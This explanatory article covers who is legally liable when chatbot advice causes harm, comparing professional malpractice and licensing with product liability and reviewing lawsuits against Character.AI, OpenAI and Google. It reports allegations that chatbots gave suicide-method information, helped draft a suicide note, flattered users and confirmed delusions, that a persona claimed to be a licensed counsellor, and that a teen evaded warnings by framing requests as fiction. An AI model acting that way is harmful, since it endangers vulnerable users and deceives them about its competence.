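# Who answers when a chatbot's personal advice causes harm: malpractice, product liability, licensing and the duty of care

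## What makes a human adviser answer for bad advice, and what changes with a chatbot?

Liability for chatbot advice concerns who, if anyone, is legally responsible when a person follows a chatbot's advice and comes to harm. The law is new and mostly unsettled. People ask chatbots about illness, medication, suicidal thoughts, legal disputes and money. A doctor, therapist or lawyer who gives careless advice on these subjects can be sued for malpractice and lose their licence. A language model, the software that writes a chatbot's replies, cannot be sued for malpractice or lose a licence. Since 2024, families and users have instead sued the companies behind the chatbots, mainly in the United States.

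The hard cases concern personal advice, which is guidance fitted to one person's situation. The leaflet in a box of pills gives general information, but telling a patient "you can stop taking them on Friday" is personal advice. People get such advice from general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and from companion chatbots, such as those on Character.AI, which act as a friend, partner or character.

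### One question, asked twice

Suppose a woman has taken alprazolam, a sedative for panic attacks, every day for two years. It makes her drowsy, so she wants to stop taking it. Stopping abruptly after long use can cause seizures, so doctors normally lower the dose gradually over weeks or months. She asks her doctor, who is in a hurry and tells her she can simply stop. Four days later she has a seizure, falls and breaks her shoulder.

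The patient can sue the doctor, and usually the clinic that employs him. She can also complain to the state medical board, which can suspend his license. He should have kept a record of the appointment, and in either proceeding he will have to explain what he asked her and why he answered as he did.

Suppose she asks a chatbot instead and gets the same answer. A court can't enter a judgment against the model because the law doesn't treat it as a person or a company. Responsibility could fall on the company that built it, perhaps a second company whose app runs on it, conceivably an executive or engineer, or the woman herself, whom the defence will blame for not asking her doctor. The medical board disciplines licence holders, and none of these companies holds a medical licence.

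*The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) retells the case of a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about cutting chloride out of his diet, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide, and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His physicians heard about the chatbot only after days of treatment. They could not retrieve the conversation, so they never learned exactly what it had told him. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over its logs, but only if someone first suspects that the chatbot played a role in the harm.

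### What binds the professional

Much of the control over human advisers comes before any harm. A doctor or counsellor must train, pass examinations and work under supervision before advising anyone alone. Licensing is meant to ensure competence, as the law professor Claudia Haupt explains in *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* (2019). *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) cites standards that require counsellors to be trained in assessing suicide risk and in recognising and reporting abuse, which state licensing rules enforce.

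Once a doctor takes on a patient, he owes her a duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care towards her. He also owes her loyalty, so he must advise in her interest rather than his own. Haupt traces both duties to an imbalance of knowledge. The patient needs the doctor's answer because she lacks the knowledge to check it. Confidentiality helps the doctor give better advice. If the patient trusts him to keep quiet, she will admit that she drinks, which changes his advice about taking a sedative.

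An adviser whose advice causes harm can face both a lawsuit and a licensing board. According to *Counselor Case Study Mental Health Therapy App*, an account by the malpractice insurer HPSO, a client, colleague, employer or another agency can file a board complaint against a counsellor, and the outcome can range from no action to loss of the licence. Boards can generally act on dangerous conduct even when it has not caused an injury that a court would compensate.

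The insurer or the employer usually pays the damages, so little of the money comes from the adviser. But American insurers must report malpractice payments to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal register that hospitals consult before they let a doctor practise there. Insurance also can't spare an adviser a suspension or a prison sentence. Prison is rare, but in 2011 a Los Angeles jury convicted Michael Jackson's doctor, Conrad Murray, of involuntary manslaughter over the anaesthetic that killed the singer.

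| What binds the adviser | When it works | On whom it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Training and licence | Before the harm | The individual, who must qualify in person |
| Duties of care and loyalty | Before, as rules to follow; after, as grounds for a claim | The individual, often the employer too |
| Confidentiality | Before, because patients speak freely; after a breach, through suits and discipline | The individual and the employer |
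| Conscience and professional ethics | Before and after | The individual alone |
| Reputation | Before, through fear of losing it; after, through lost patients | The individual and the practice |
| Malpractice suit | After; before, as a threat | The individual as defendant; insurer or employer for most of the money |
| Insurance | Before, through premiums and conditions; after, through payment | The insurer; the individual through dearer cover |
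| Discipline by a board | After a complaint; before, as a threat | The individual alone |
| Criminal prosecution | After, in grave cases | Mostly the individual |

This system does not catch every violation. *So You Wanna Be a Life Coach?*, an article for therapists in Psychotherapy Networker, estimates that most seemingly minor violations go unnoticed, though a therapist can lose their licence and livelihood over one that leads to a complaint. A fair assessment of chatbots would compare them with this imperfect system.

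### How a court decides who pays

Most claims over bad advice are for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant must prove duty, breach, causation and damage, each as more likely than not. Suppose a doctor tells a patient who has taken alprazolam for two years to stop at once, and she then has a seizure. The doctor plainly owed her a duty of reasonable care. She must prove that he breached it because his advice fell below the standard of care. She must also prove causation, meaning that she stopped because of what he told her and that stopping brought on the seizure. If she had already thrown the pills away before the appointment, her claim would fail however bad the advice was. Finally, she must prove damage, a loss that the law compensates, such as her broken shoulder and lost wages. She could not sue over reckless advice that she ignored, because it would have caused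 her no loss.

Malpractice is negligence by a professional towards a patient or client. The four elements of negligence stay the same, but the profession sets the standard. A doctor's advice is judged against what a competent doctor would have told the patient, and in practice the patient needs another doctor to testify to that. Haupt raises an awkward question about applying this standard to AI: what does the standard of care become once a system diagnoses better than human doctors do?

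In strict product liability, by contrast, the court looks at the product and need not find that anyone was careless. If the woman's tablets had contained twice the dose on the label, she could recover from the manufacturer even if it had made them carefully. She would still have to show that the defect caused her injury. Claims over a faulty design or a missing warning take more argument than claims over a manufacturing error like this one. A chatbot would have to count as a product before anyone could bring any of these claims over it.

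These regimes can be combined. *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) proposes strict liability for now, while AI is still new to ordinary life. Later, courts would apply a professional standard to the parts of AI work that require discretion and on which experts disagree, and ordinary reasonable care where experts can agree on a baseline. The professional in this scheme is the person who builds the system, so the standard is quite different from asking what a competent doctor would have told the patient.

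Many court rulings on chatbots are rulings on a motion to dismiss (in California state courts, a demurrer), so they decide less than the headlines suggest. The company files this motion to ask the judge to end the case at the outset. The judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would add up to a legal claim. If the motion fails, nobody has yet shown that the chatbot wrote what the family alleges, that it was defective or that it caused a death. The two sides then exchange documents and question witnesses, and the company can still win before or at trial. If the motion succeeds, the judge dismisses the claim as written but often lets the family try again with better facts. A trial court's ruling on the motion does not bind other courts. When a claim survives the motion, the parties often settle, and then no court decides whether the company is liable.

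### What is left when the adviser is a model

The model owns nothing, holds no licence and has no career to lose, so every legal consequence has to fall on a company or a person. A company has money, a reputation and perhaps insurance, and its staff have consciences, so several rows of the table still apply in some form. But there is no individual who gave the patient the advice and has to answer for it.

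Professional discipline loses the most force with a chatbot. Haupt observes that the threat of sanctions may bring a human back to the professional standard but is unlikely to have that effect on an AI. A regulator could turn to the programmers instead, but she argues that this fits less well the more independently the system operates and the more its departures from the standard result from machine learning. When she wrote, AI mostly assisted professionals, and the supervising doctor's licence could cover it. It still can where a clinic uses such a tool under supervision, but the woman at midnight had no supervising doctor.

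However, a sanction that led a chatbot company to correct its model could do more good than many board hearings. Suspending one careless doctor protects only that doctor's patients. DeVerna and colleagues note that when a company corrects its model, the answer changes for every user at once. For the same reason, a faulty answer about sedatives can reach everyone who asks.

Iftikhar and colleagues spent 18 months studying whether a developer could get a model to follow the profession's code by instructing it to. Seven trained peer counsellors wrote instructions based on cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking therapy, and tried them on themselves in 110 sessions. Three licensed psychologists then reviewed 27 simulated sessions. The researchers sorted the failures into 15 kinds of ethical violation, including poor handling of suicidal feelings. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude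 3 and are now several generations old, so the findings are weak evidence of how often current systems fail. But a psychologist who kept making such errors would risk a complaint to the licensing board, and nobody can file one against any model.

A liability gap is a harm for which existing law makes no person or company pay. An accountability gap is a harm for which nobody has to explain the conduct, face judgment on it and bear a sanction. One can exist without the other. If the chatbot company settles with the woman on confidential terms and admits nothing, she has been paid, but no one has explained why the model generated advice to stop. If the doctor had treated her and she had waited too long to sue, she would get no damages, but the board could still call him to a hearing. If she had used a free model on her own laptop, altered by an anonymous hobbyist, she could easily face both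 gaps.

### How many people ask, and why

Between a quarter and a third of American adults now ask chatbots health questions, depending on how the pollster words the question. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 32 per cent had done so in the past year. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports a share of 34 per cent from a June survey of 3,488 adults, with 15 per cent of all adults using a chatbot to help decide whether to see a doctor. Questions like the one about alprazolam are common. EMARKETER's *Consumer use of AI for health questions doubles* cites a December 2025 Rock Health survey in which 55 per cent of those who used chatbots for health had checked prescription drugs and side effects.

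KFF put the share for mental health at 16 per cent of adults and 28 per cent of those under 30. It was 30 per cent among people without health insurance and 14 per cent among the insured. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites a Common Sense Media estimate that 52 per cent of American teenagers interact with a companion chatbot at least a few times a month, though not all of those interactions involve advice.

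Speed was the most common motive among the health users in the KFF poll, with 65 per cent calling quick answers a major reason, while 36 per cent felt more comfortable looking things up privately. Nineteen per cent could not afford to see a provider, rising to 32 per cent of users with household incomes under $40,000, and 18 per cent had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) reports similar reasons from a West Health-Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults: among recent users, 27 per cent did not want to pay for a visit and 14 per cent could not. Cost does not explain all of the use, since Pew Research Center found more use among upper-income adults (48 per cent) than lower-income ones (28 per cent).

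Some users want privacy, but DeVerna and colleagues point out that the health-privacy rules that bind a clinic do not currently apply to mainstream chatbots. Even so, 41 per cent of the health users in the KFF poll had uploaded personal medical information such as test results.

The most telling figure for liability in the same poll may be how many people went on to see a professional. Of those who had asked about physical health, 58 per cent later followed up with a doctor or other provider, but only 42 per cent of those who had asked about mental health saw a mental health professional. The mental health group had only 234 people, so the true share could be anywhere from about a third to a half. Even if it was half, the other half had no professional who might have caught a mistake.

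### Why not treat it like a friend, a book or a search engine?

People have always taken advice from sources they cannot sue for malpractice. A friend who tells the woman to stop her pills owes her no professional duty. The publisher of a home medical guide is generally not liable for the ideas in it. A search engine shows pages that other people wrote, and in the United States a 1996 statute, Section 230, shields online services from liability for content that others supply. If the law treats chatbots like these sources, a patient who relies on one does so at her own risk.

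Each of these sources lacks something that a chatbot has. The friend knows her situation but claims no expertise and runs no business. The book sounds expert but cannot take account of her two years on the drug. The search engine leaves her to compare several sources, whereas chatbots commonly give a single answer. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) argues that this hides the alternatives and the disagreements. It adds that the conventions of conversation lead users to treat the output as a competent partner's, even when they know it is automated. Some products encourage this. Iftikhar and colleagues describe a Character.AI persona named "Therapist" that claimed to be a licensed counsellor and had held 40.1 million conversations. A small notice underneath told users to treat everything it said as fiction.

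Information also becomes harder to distinguish from advice once a system weighs one person's circumstances and recommends what to do. An opinion piece summarised in CLEAR's *Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"* makes this argument for law, medicine and financial services.

None of this shows that chatbot advice should carry the same liability as a doctor's. Users mostly know that they are not talking to a doctor, and a company that fears lawsuits may have its chatbot refuse health questions. DeVerna and colleagues concede that a chatbot may be the only medical advice some people can afford, and those people would lose the most. Yet leaving chatbots alone also harms some of them. Answers in languages other than English have been markedly less accurate, according to evidence the same researchers cite, and a patient without a regular doctor has nobody to notice the error.

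## What do the lawsuits allege, and where do they stand?

The best-known lawsuits over chatbot conversations involve suicide or delusions, and wrong answers about medication play a smaller part. Most of what the public knows about these cases comes from complaints, in which the plaintiffs' lawyers set out the claims and choose which passages of a long chat to quote. No jury has yet heard the evidence in any of the cases below, so the accounts of what the chatbots wrote and what resulted from it are allegations.

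### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. For months he had been talking to a Character.AI companion chatbot modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired both founders. Her lawyers describe it as the first US wrongful death suit against an AI company.

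Garcia alleges that her son Sewell's conversations with the chatbot turned sexually explicit, that he withdrew from the people around him, and that the company sold an untested product without adequate safeguards. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* describes screenshots from her complaint in which the chatbot asks Sewell whether he has been considering suicide. He answers that he is worried about a painful death, and the chatbot's reply seems to normalize or even encourage suicide. In their last exchange, the character urged him to "come home". A jury is now unlikely to decide whether that line was a fictional character's endearment or an invitation to die.

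The defendants asked the federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims go forward. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025) reports three new complaints in federal courts within two days that September. One family's case concerned a 13-year-old girl in Colorado who died in November 2023 after confiding suicidal thoughts to several Character.AI bots.

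In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle Garcia's case and four related ones. The terms are confidential and the companies admitted no wrongdoing, according to Open Class Actions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* (2026). An agreement in principle still has to become a signed contract. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation that represents Garcia, still listed her case as active on 18 February, though the listing may have been out of date.

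The settlement may close the liability gap for these five families, but an accountability gap remains because no court judged what the companies did and the public cannot learn what they paid. Other families' suits against Character.AI were still pending in June 2026, and none had led to a finding of liability. The company declared bankruptcy that October, which normally freezes lawsuits against it.

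### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, later found his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone. In August 2025 they sued ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court. Their *First Amended Complaint* also names ten unidentified employees and ten unidentified investors as defendants.

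Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding suicidal thoughts to it by November. His parents allege that over the following months it gave him information about methods, helped him draft a suicide note and discouraged him from telling his mother how he felt. Courthouse News reports that they say it became their son's "suicide coach". They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software repeatedly flagged his messages and that nobody at the company acted.

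Adam's parents also allege that OpenAI removed a safeguard that had ended conversations about suicide, and then released GPT-4o, the model Adam used. If they can prove this, it would count heavily against OpenAI, because the company would have known of the danger and chosen to accept it.

The Raines bring seven claims. Four allege design defects in ChatGPT and failure to warn its users, each pleaded once as strict product liability and once as negligence. The fifth relies on California's unfair competition law, under which a judge can order a company to change its practices or return money but cannot award damages. The last two are wrongful death and survival claims. A wrongful death claim compensates the parents for their own loss, such as funeral costs and the support their son would have given them. A survival claim is the one Adam could have brought if he had lived, and it passes to his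 family.

OpenAI responded in November 2025, calling Adam's death devastating but denying responsibility. The company said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times. It said he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, had looked for information on suicide elsewhere, including on another AI platform, and had got around the chatbot's warnings by saying he was developing a fictional character. OpenAI also said he had told the chatbot about cries for help that the people around him ignored, and that he had broken the company's terms of use.

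Much of what both sides say could be true. A chatbot can recommend a crisis line a hundred times and still help a user plan a suicide between those referrals. A court would then have to decide whether the referrals were an adequate safeguard for a user who kept coming back, and whether the conversations contributed to a death that Adam's earlier difficulties might have led to anyway.

OpenAI asked the Raines for footage of Adam's memorial services, the names of attendees, and a list of everyone who had supervised him in the past five years. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the requests "despicable". Evidence about the rest of a person's life is relevant when a defendant disputes the cause of death, so other families who sue can expect similar requests.

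### Seven suits in one day

On 6 November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project (now Tech Justice Law) filed seven more suits against OpenAI and Altman in California. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs say that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was manipulative and dangerously sycophantic. A sycophantic model tends to agree with its users and flatter them, even when they are wrong.

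Four of the suits concern deaths by suicide:

- Zane Shamblin, 23, had recently finished a master's degree. His parents allege that ChatGPT sent him approving messages in the hours before he died.
- Amaurie Lacey, 17, had turned to ChatGPT for help. His father alleges that it caused addiction and depression and then gave him information about suicide methods.
- Joshua Enneking had asked when the company would report a user to the authorities. ChatGPT's reply was that only imminent plans with specific details would lead to a report. His mother alleges that he then supplied such details and nobody intervened.
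- Joseph Ceccanti, 48, had been in hospital with a psychotic episode. His wife alleges that ChatGPT had caused his delusions, and that he went back to using it, stopped therapy and died in August 2025.

The other three plaintiffs survived. Allan Brooks, 48, Hannah Madden, 32, and Jacob Irwin, 30, say ChatGPT drew them into delusions, and Madden and Irwin say they also became suicidal. Tech Justice Law Project lists involuntary commitment to hospital, damage to professional reputation and debt among the survivors' harms. These losses are harder to present to a jury than a death, but the survivors can describe in person how they came to believe what the chatbot wrote.

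The lawyers set out the cases' common theory in a summary filed with San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). They argue that several features of GPT-4o together made people psychologically dependent on it: a memory that stored intimate details across conversations, humanlike displays of empathy, sycophancy, constant prompts to keep talking, and availability at any hour. Cases as different as Lacey's and Brooks's are easier to combine under this theory because it focuses on OpenAI's design decisions rather than any single bad reply.

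All seven suits plead strict product liability, negligence and unfair business practices. The four families who lost someone also claim negligence per se, in which breaking a safety law itself counts as a failure to take care. They cite a California law that makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage a suicide, and Shamblin's parents also cite the manslaughter statute. These are still civil claims for money, so they don't need a prosecutor's agreement. None of the suits in the summary pleads malpractice, the claim a patient would bring against a therapist who had written the same messages.

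OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking when the families filed them, and said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and direct people to real-world support. It has since argued in court filings that ChatGPT is a service. If the courts agree, the strict product liability claims could fail, and the families would then have to prove carelessness.

### One judge for the California cases

By the end of January 2026, plaintiffs had filed such suits in Los Angeles, San Francisco, San Diego and Alameda counties in California. The lawyers behind the November suits wanted a coordinated proceeding, which puts similar cases from several counties before one judge. Each family keeps its own case and claim for damages, but the judge decides the common legal questions once, and company witnesses give pretrial testimony once instead of a dozen times. The lawyers expected to question at least 20 OpenAI staff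 and 15 experts. They cited as precedent a 1992 appeal that allowed about 600 breast implant suits to be coordinated, even though the implants came from different makers and had different designs.

OpenAI supported the petition to coordinate the cases. Adam Raine's parents opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman whose son killed her. The Raines had sued more than two months before the others, so they had more to lose from a delay. Judge Stephen Murphy heard the arguments on 30 January and granted the petition on 3 February 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* reports that the Judicial Council, which runs California's courts, then approved coordination in San Francisco under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, number 5431.

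Murphy's order, the best evidence of how many cases the proceeding joined, lists 12: the Raines' case, the seven from November, First County Bank's, and three from early 2026, DeCruise, Jacquez and Gray. In Gray, a mother is suing over the death of her 40-year-old son. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) gives the total as 13, probably because it includes Knowlton v. OpenAI. The lawyers had put Knowlton on a list they sent to the court, but Murphy left it out because he had no evidence that they had given proper notice of it. Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026) gives the initial batch as ten.

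Murphy also paused all 12 cases until a permanent judge took over. During the pause, neither side could pursue a demurrer, California's version of a motion to dismiss. This is partly why there has been no ruling on whether the claims in the oldest case against OpenAI are legally sound.

In August 2026 Ethan Schulman, the permanent judge, appointed four lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, a fifth as liaison and a steering committee of six. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) lists Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI and reports that Schulman threatened to restructure the team if its members did not cooperate. In a proceeding of this size, the judge usually picks a few cases to try first. Their outcomes help both sides estimate what the remaining claims are worth, and many of the remaining claims then settle. Public reports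 up to early December 2026 mention no ruling on a demurrer, no trial date and no choice of first cases.

### The cases that came later

The proceeding had grown to 33 cases by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The newer complaints are more varied than the first group. Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm* reports that Paul Hebert, founder of the AI Recovery Collective, sued in May over psychological harm, alleging that OpenAI failed to respond to four notices about suicide that it received in 2025. In June a Canadian mother sued in California over her daughter's suicide (Law360, *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*). Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*, describes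 a San Francisco suit by a man with bipolar disorder who says the chatbot fed his manic thinking before he tried to kill himself.

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Rabieh in Lebanon, died by suicide on 22 April 2026. His father, Charbel, sued in San Francisco that October. Mathias had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. Charbel alleges that the conversations changed after Mathias mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher. He says ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor and introduced bleak ideas about existence that Mathias had not asked about. Charbel told KQED that the words "eudaimonia", the Greek term for a life well lived, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, 2026).

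According to the lawsuit, Mathias asked ChatGPT in late March whether he should kill himself. The family alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone, that it romanticised the deaths of ancient philosophers, and that on the day he died it helped him schedule social media posts to appear after his death. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says that Mathias had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If the evidence supports this, OpenAI would find it harder to use the argument it makes in Adam Raine's case, where it blames earlier illness. But the lack of another known cause would not by itself prove that ChatGPT was a cause of Mathias's death.

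The first eight cases all concern GPT-4o and harm that began in or after April 2025. Mathias died a year later, so his father may have to prove a defect in a newer version of ChatGPT with different safeguards, which may make the family's case harder.

Tech Justice Law filed two other suits alongside Habib's, for Mariah Hill and Garrett Works. Both suits allege that months of conversation with ChatGPT led to psychosis, from which the plaintiffs are now recovering. Hill had hoped to communicate with a loved one who had died, and Works had wanted a reliable source of information. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists a fourth suit, which James Gates brought the same day. Some of the other newer private suits are about medical advice rather than a mental crisis, and nine states have also sued OpenAI.

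### Two estates, two courts

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. Police established those facts, but ChatGPT's part in the deaths is disputed. Soelberg believed that his mother was plotting against him. In the conversations at issue, ChatGPT's replies supported his suspicion that she had put drugs in the air vents of his car, and described symbols on a restaurant receipt as linking her to a demon.

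Adams's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in San Francisco Superior Court in December 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the estate accuses OpenAI of designing a defective product that confirmed Soelberg's delusions about his mother. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it would review the filings. This is First County Bank's case, now part of proceeding 5431. Unlike the other victims in the proceeding's early cases, Adams took no part in the harmful conversations. She had not accepted any terms of use or seen any warnings, and she could not have closed the chat.

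Soelberg's own estate brought a separate suit in federal court in San Francisco. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or at least pause it, since the family was already suing the same defendants in state court over the same events. He refused on 13 April 2026. The two suits are on behalf of different people, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* explains. Seeborg reasoned that the state proceedings would not resolve all the claims before him, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

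The ruling settled only where and when the case could go ahead. Seeborg did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it contributed to either death. As a result of the ruling, OpenAI has to defend itself in two courts at once, and the federal judge may decide some of the shared legal questions before Schulman does.

### Gavalas v. Google

The allegations extend beyond ChatGPT. Jonathan Gavalas, 36, died by suicide on 2 October 2025 after long conversations with Google's chatbot, Gemini. His father sued Google for wrongful death in federal court in California in March 2026. He alleges that Gemini convinced Jonathan that he was on a covert mission to free his sentient AI wife while federal agents pursued him. He also alleges that Jonathan, believing this, tried to carry out an attack near Miami International Airport that could have killed many people.

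Google replied that Gemini had told Jonathan it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis line many times. OpenAI makes much the same defence in Adam Raine's case. In both cases, the company relies on the safe replies in the conversation and the family on the dangerous ones, so a court will need to see the full logs. No ruling on the substance of the father's claims against Google had been reported by early December 2026.

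### Where the cases stand

None of these cases is known to have reached a verdict on the merits. The Character.AI settlements have come closest to a final outcome, but they resolved none of the disputed facts.

| Case | Court and filing date | Alleged harm | Main claims | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Federal, Florida; October 2024 | Suicide of Sewell Setzer, 14 | Product liability, negligence, wrongful death | Settled in principle, January 2026; no admission |
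| Raine v. OpenAI | San Francisco; August 2025 | Suicide of Adam Raine, 16 | Product liability, negligence, wrongful death | In proceeding 5431 |
| Shamblin, Lacey, Enneking and Fox (for Ceccanti) v. OpenAI | Los Angeles and San Francisco; November 2025 | Four suicides | Product liability, negligence, wrongful death | In proceeding 5431 |
| Brooks, Madden and Irwin v. OpenAI | Los Angeles and San Francisco; November 2025 | Delusions; suicidal thoughts in two cases | Product liability, negligence, unfair business practices | In proceeding 5431 |
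| First County Bank v. OpenAI | San Francisco; December 2025 | Killing of Suzanne Adams, 83 | Product liability, wrongful death | In proceeding 5431 |
| Soelberg's estate v. OpenAI | Federal, San Francisco; before April 2026 | Soelberg's suicide after he killed his mother | Wrongful death | Continuing; judge refused to dismiss or pause it |
| Gavalas v. Google | Federal, California; March 2026 | Suicide of Jonathan Gavalas, 36 | Wrongful death | No ruling reported |
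| Habib v. OpenAI | San Francisco; October 2026 | Suicide of Mathias Habib, 15 | Product liability, negligence, wrongful death | In proceeding 5431 |
| Hill and Works v. OpenAI | San Francisco; October 2026 | Psychosis | Product liability, negligence | Lawyers expected both to join proceeding 5431 |

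## Is a chatbot a product, and when is its design defective?

To win a product liability claim, a family must persuade the court that product liability law covers chatbots, and then prove that the chatbot's design was defective. OpenAI disputes the first point, describing ChatGPT in its filings as a "software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

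### Why families prefer product liability

Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness. Courts developed it for mass-produced goods, whose buyers never dealt with the manufacturer and could not check for hidden faults. The manufacturer could prevent those faults or insure against them, and spread the cost across all its customers. Strict liability can also protect bystanders, as the supreme courts of California and Florida held in 1969 and 1976. This matters for the estate of Suzanne Adams, because it was her son who talked to the chatbot. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) points out that classifying something as a product brings in a whole body of law, including claims over design, manufacturing and warnings, and in some cases punitive damages.

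Strict liability does not cover services. If a hairdresser burns a customer's scalp, the customer has to prove carelessness. She knows whom to blame because she dealt with the hairdresser directly, and the hairdresser fitted the work to her, so the same fault does not repeat as it would on a production line.

Software doesn't fit neatly into the category of product or service. Millions of people use the same version of ChatGPT, as they might the same model of car, but each has a different conversation. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American law that courts often follow, defines products as tangible goods, plus things such as electricity that people buy and use in a similar way. Judges have disagreed about whether apps are products. In 2022 a Florida trial judge decided that the Lyft app was a product, in a suit by someone hit by a Lyft driver whom the app had allegedly distracted.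 The following year a California judge found Facebook more like a service. The European Union avoids this dispute by including software in its definition of a product.

### The mushroom book

Even if an app is a product, the words in it may not be. In 1988 some mushroom enthusiasts relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat, became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher, Putnam, and lost on every claim. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, distinguished the physical book, which may be a product, from the ideas in it, which are not. The readers could have brought a product claim if the ink had poisoned them.

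Judge Joseph Sneed mainly worried that authors would stop writing if they had to pay for every injury their words caused, however careful they had been. The mushroom hunters suggested limiting strict liability to books that give instructions for dangerous activities. Sneed replied that nobody could draw that line clearly, since so many ideas are linked to some action. He also listed earlier cases that readers had lost, including one about a nursing student who injured herself with a constipation remedy from a textbook and another about a reader who died of complications from a diet described in a book. A company whose chatbot gave the same advice would want to rely on those cases.

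Sneed accepted one exception, for aeronautical charts, which several courts had treated as products. One of those charts left out the highest ground near a landing site. A pilot uses a chart as a technical tool, like a compass, while Sneed compared the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass. He added that computer software "that fails to yield the result for which it was designed" might also count as a product. The remark was an aside and doesn't bind any court, but chatbot plaintiffs can cite it.

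A chatbot's advice has something in common with both. Suppose it tells the woman taking alprazolam that she can stop on Friday. The answer consists of words, like the mushroom guide, but she uses it as a pilot uses a chart, to decide what to do next in her own situation. Putnam bought finished copies of the guide from a British publisher and neither wrote nor edited the text, whereas OpenAI built the system that generates the replies. That difference may help a family prove fault, but it doesn't make the words a product.

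### What the judge decided in Garcia

The best-known ruling on whether a chatbot is a product came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the suit over Sewell Setzer's death. On 21 May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss Megan Garcia's product liability claims. Judge Anne Conway accepted that courts do not usually treat words and ideas as products, and cited failed suits over video games and Dungeons & Dragons. She then separated Garcia's complaints about content from those about design.

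The complaints about content concerned the sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide. The complaints about design were that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent material, and gave its characters human mannerisms, such as stuttering and saying "Uhm". Conway ruled that the app was a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app". The ruling did not cover claims that arose from the ideas expressed in the app.

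Conway linked the two groups, writing that the characters' messages may have harmed Sewell but that those exchanges "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". This is easier to accept for some defects than for others. A strict age limit could have kept a 14-year-old off the app, which was rated 12 and over at the time. It is harder to see how the stuttering made a sexual conversation possible.

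Other judges may follow Conway's ruling, but it does not bind them because it is a trial judge's decision on a motion to dismiss, and she was applying Florida law. The defendants wanted an appeals court to review the order early. The *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) from FIRE, a free speech organisation, supports them and argues that early decisions about a new technology influence later ones. In federal court, a company has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, and Conway denied permission in July 2025. The parties then agreed to settle, so an appeals court is unlikely ever to review her reasoning.

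Conway ruled that product liability law could apply to the app's design, but she left open whether Garcia could prove a defect. Lawyers disagree about how much she decided. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes whether the app is a product as still an open question when the claims went ahead, which seems too cautious given her ruling.

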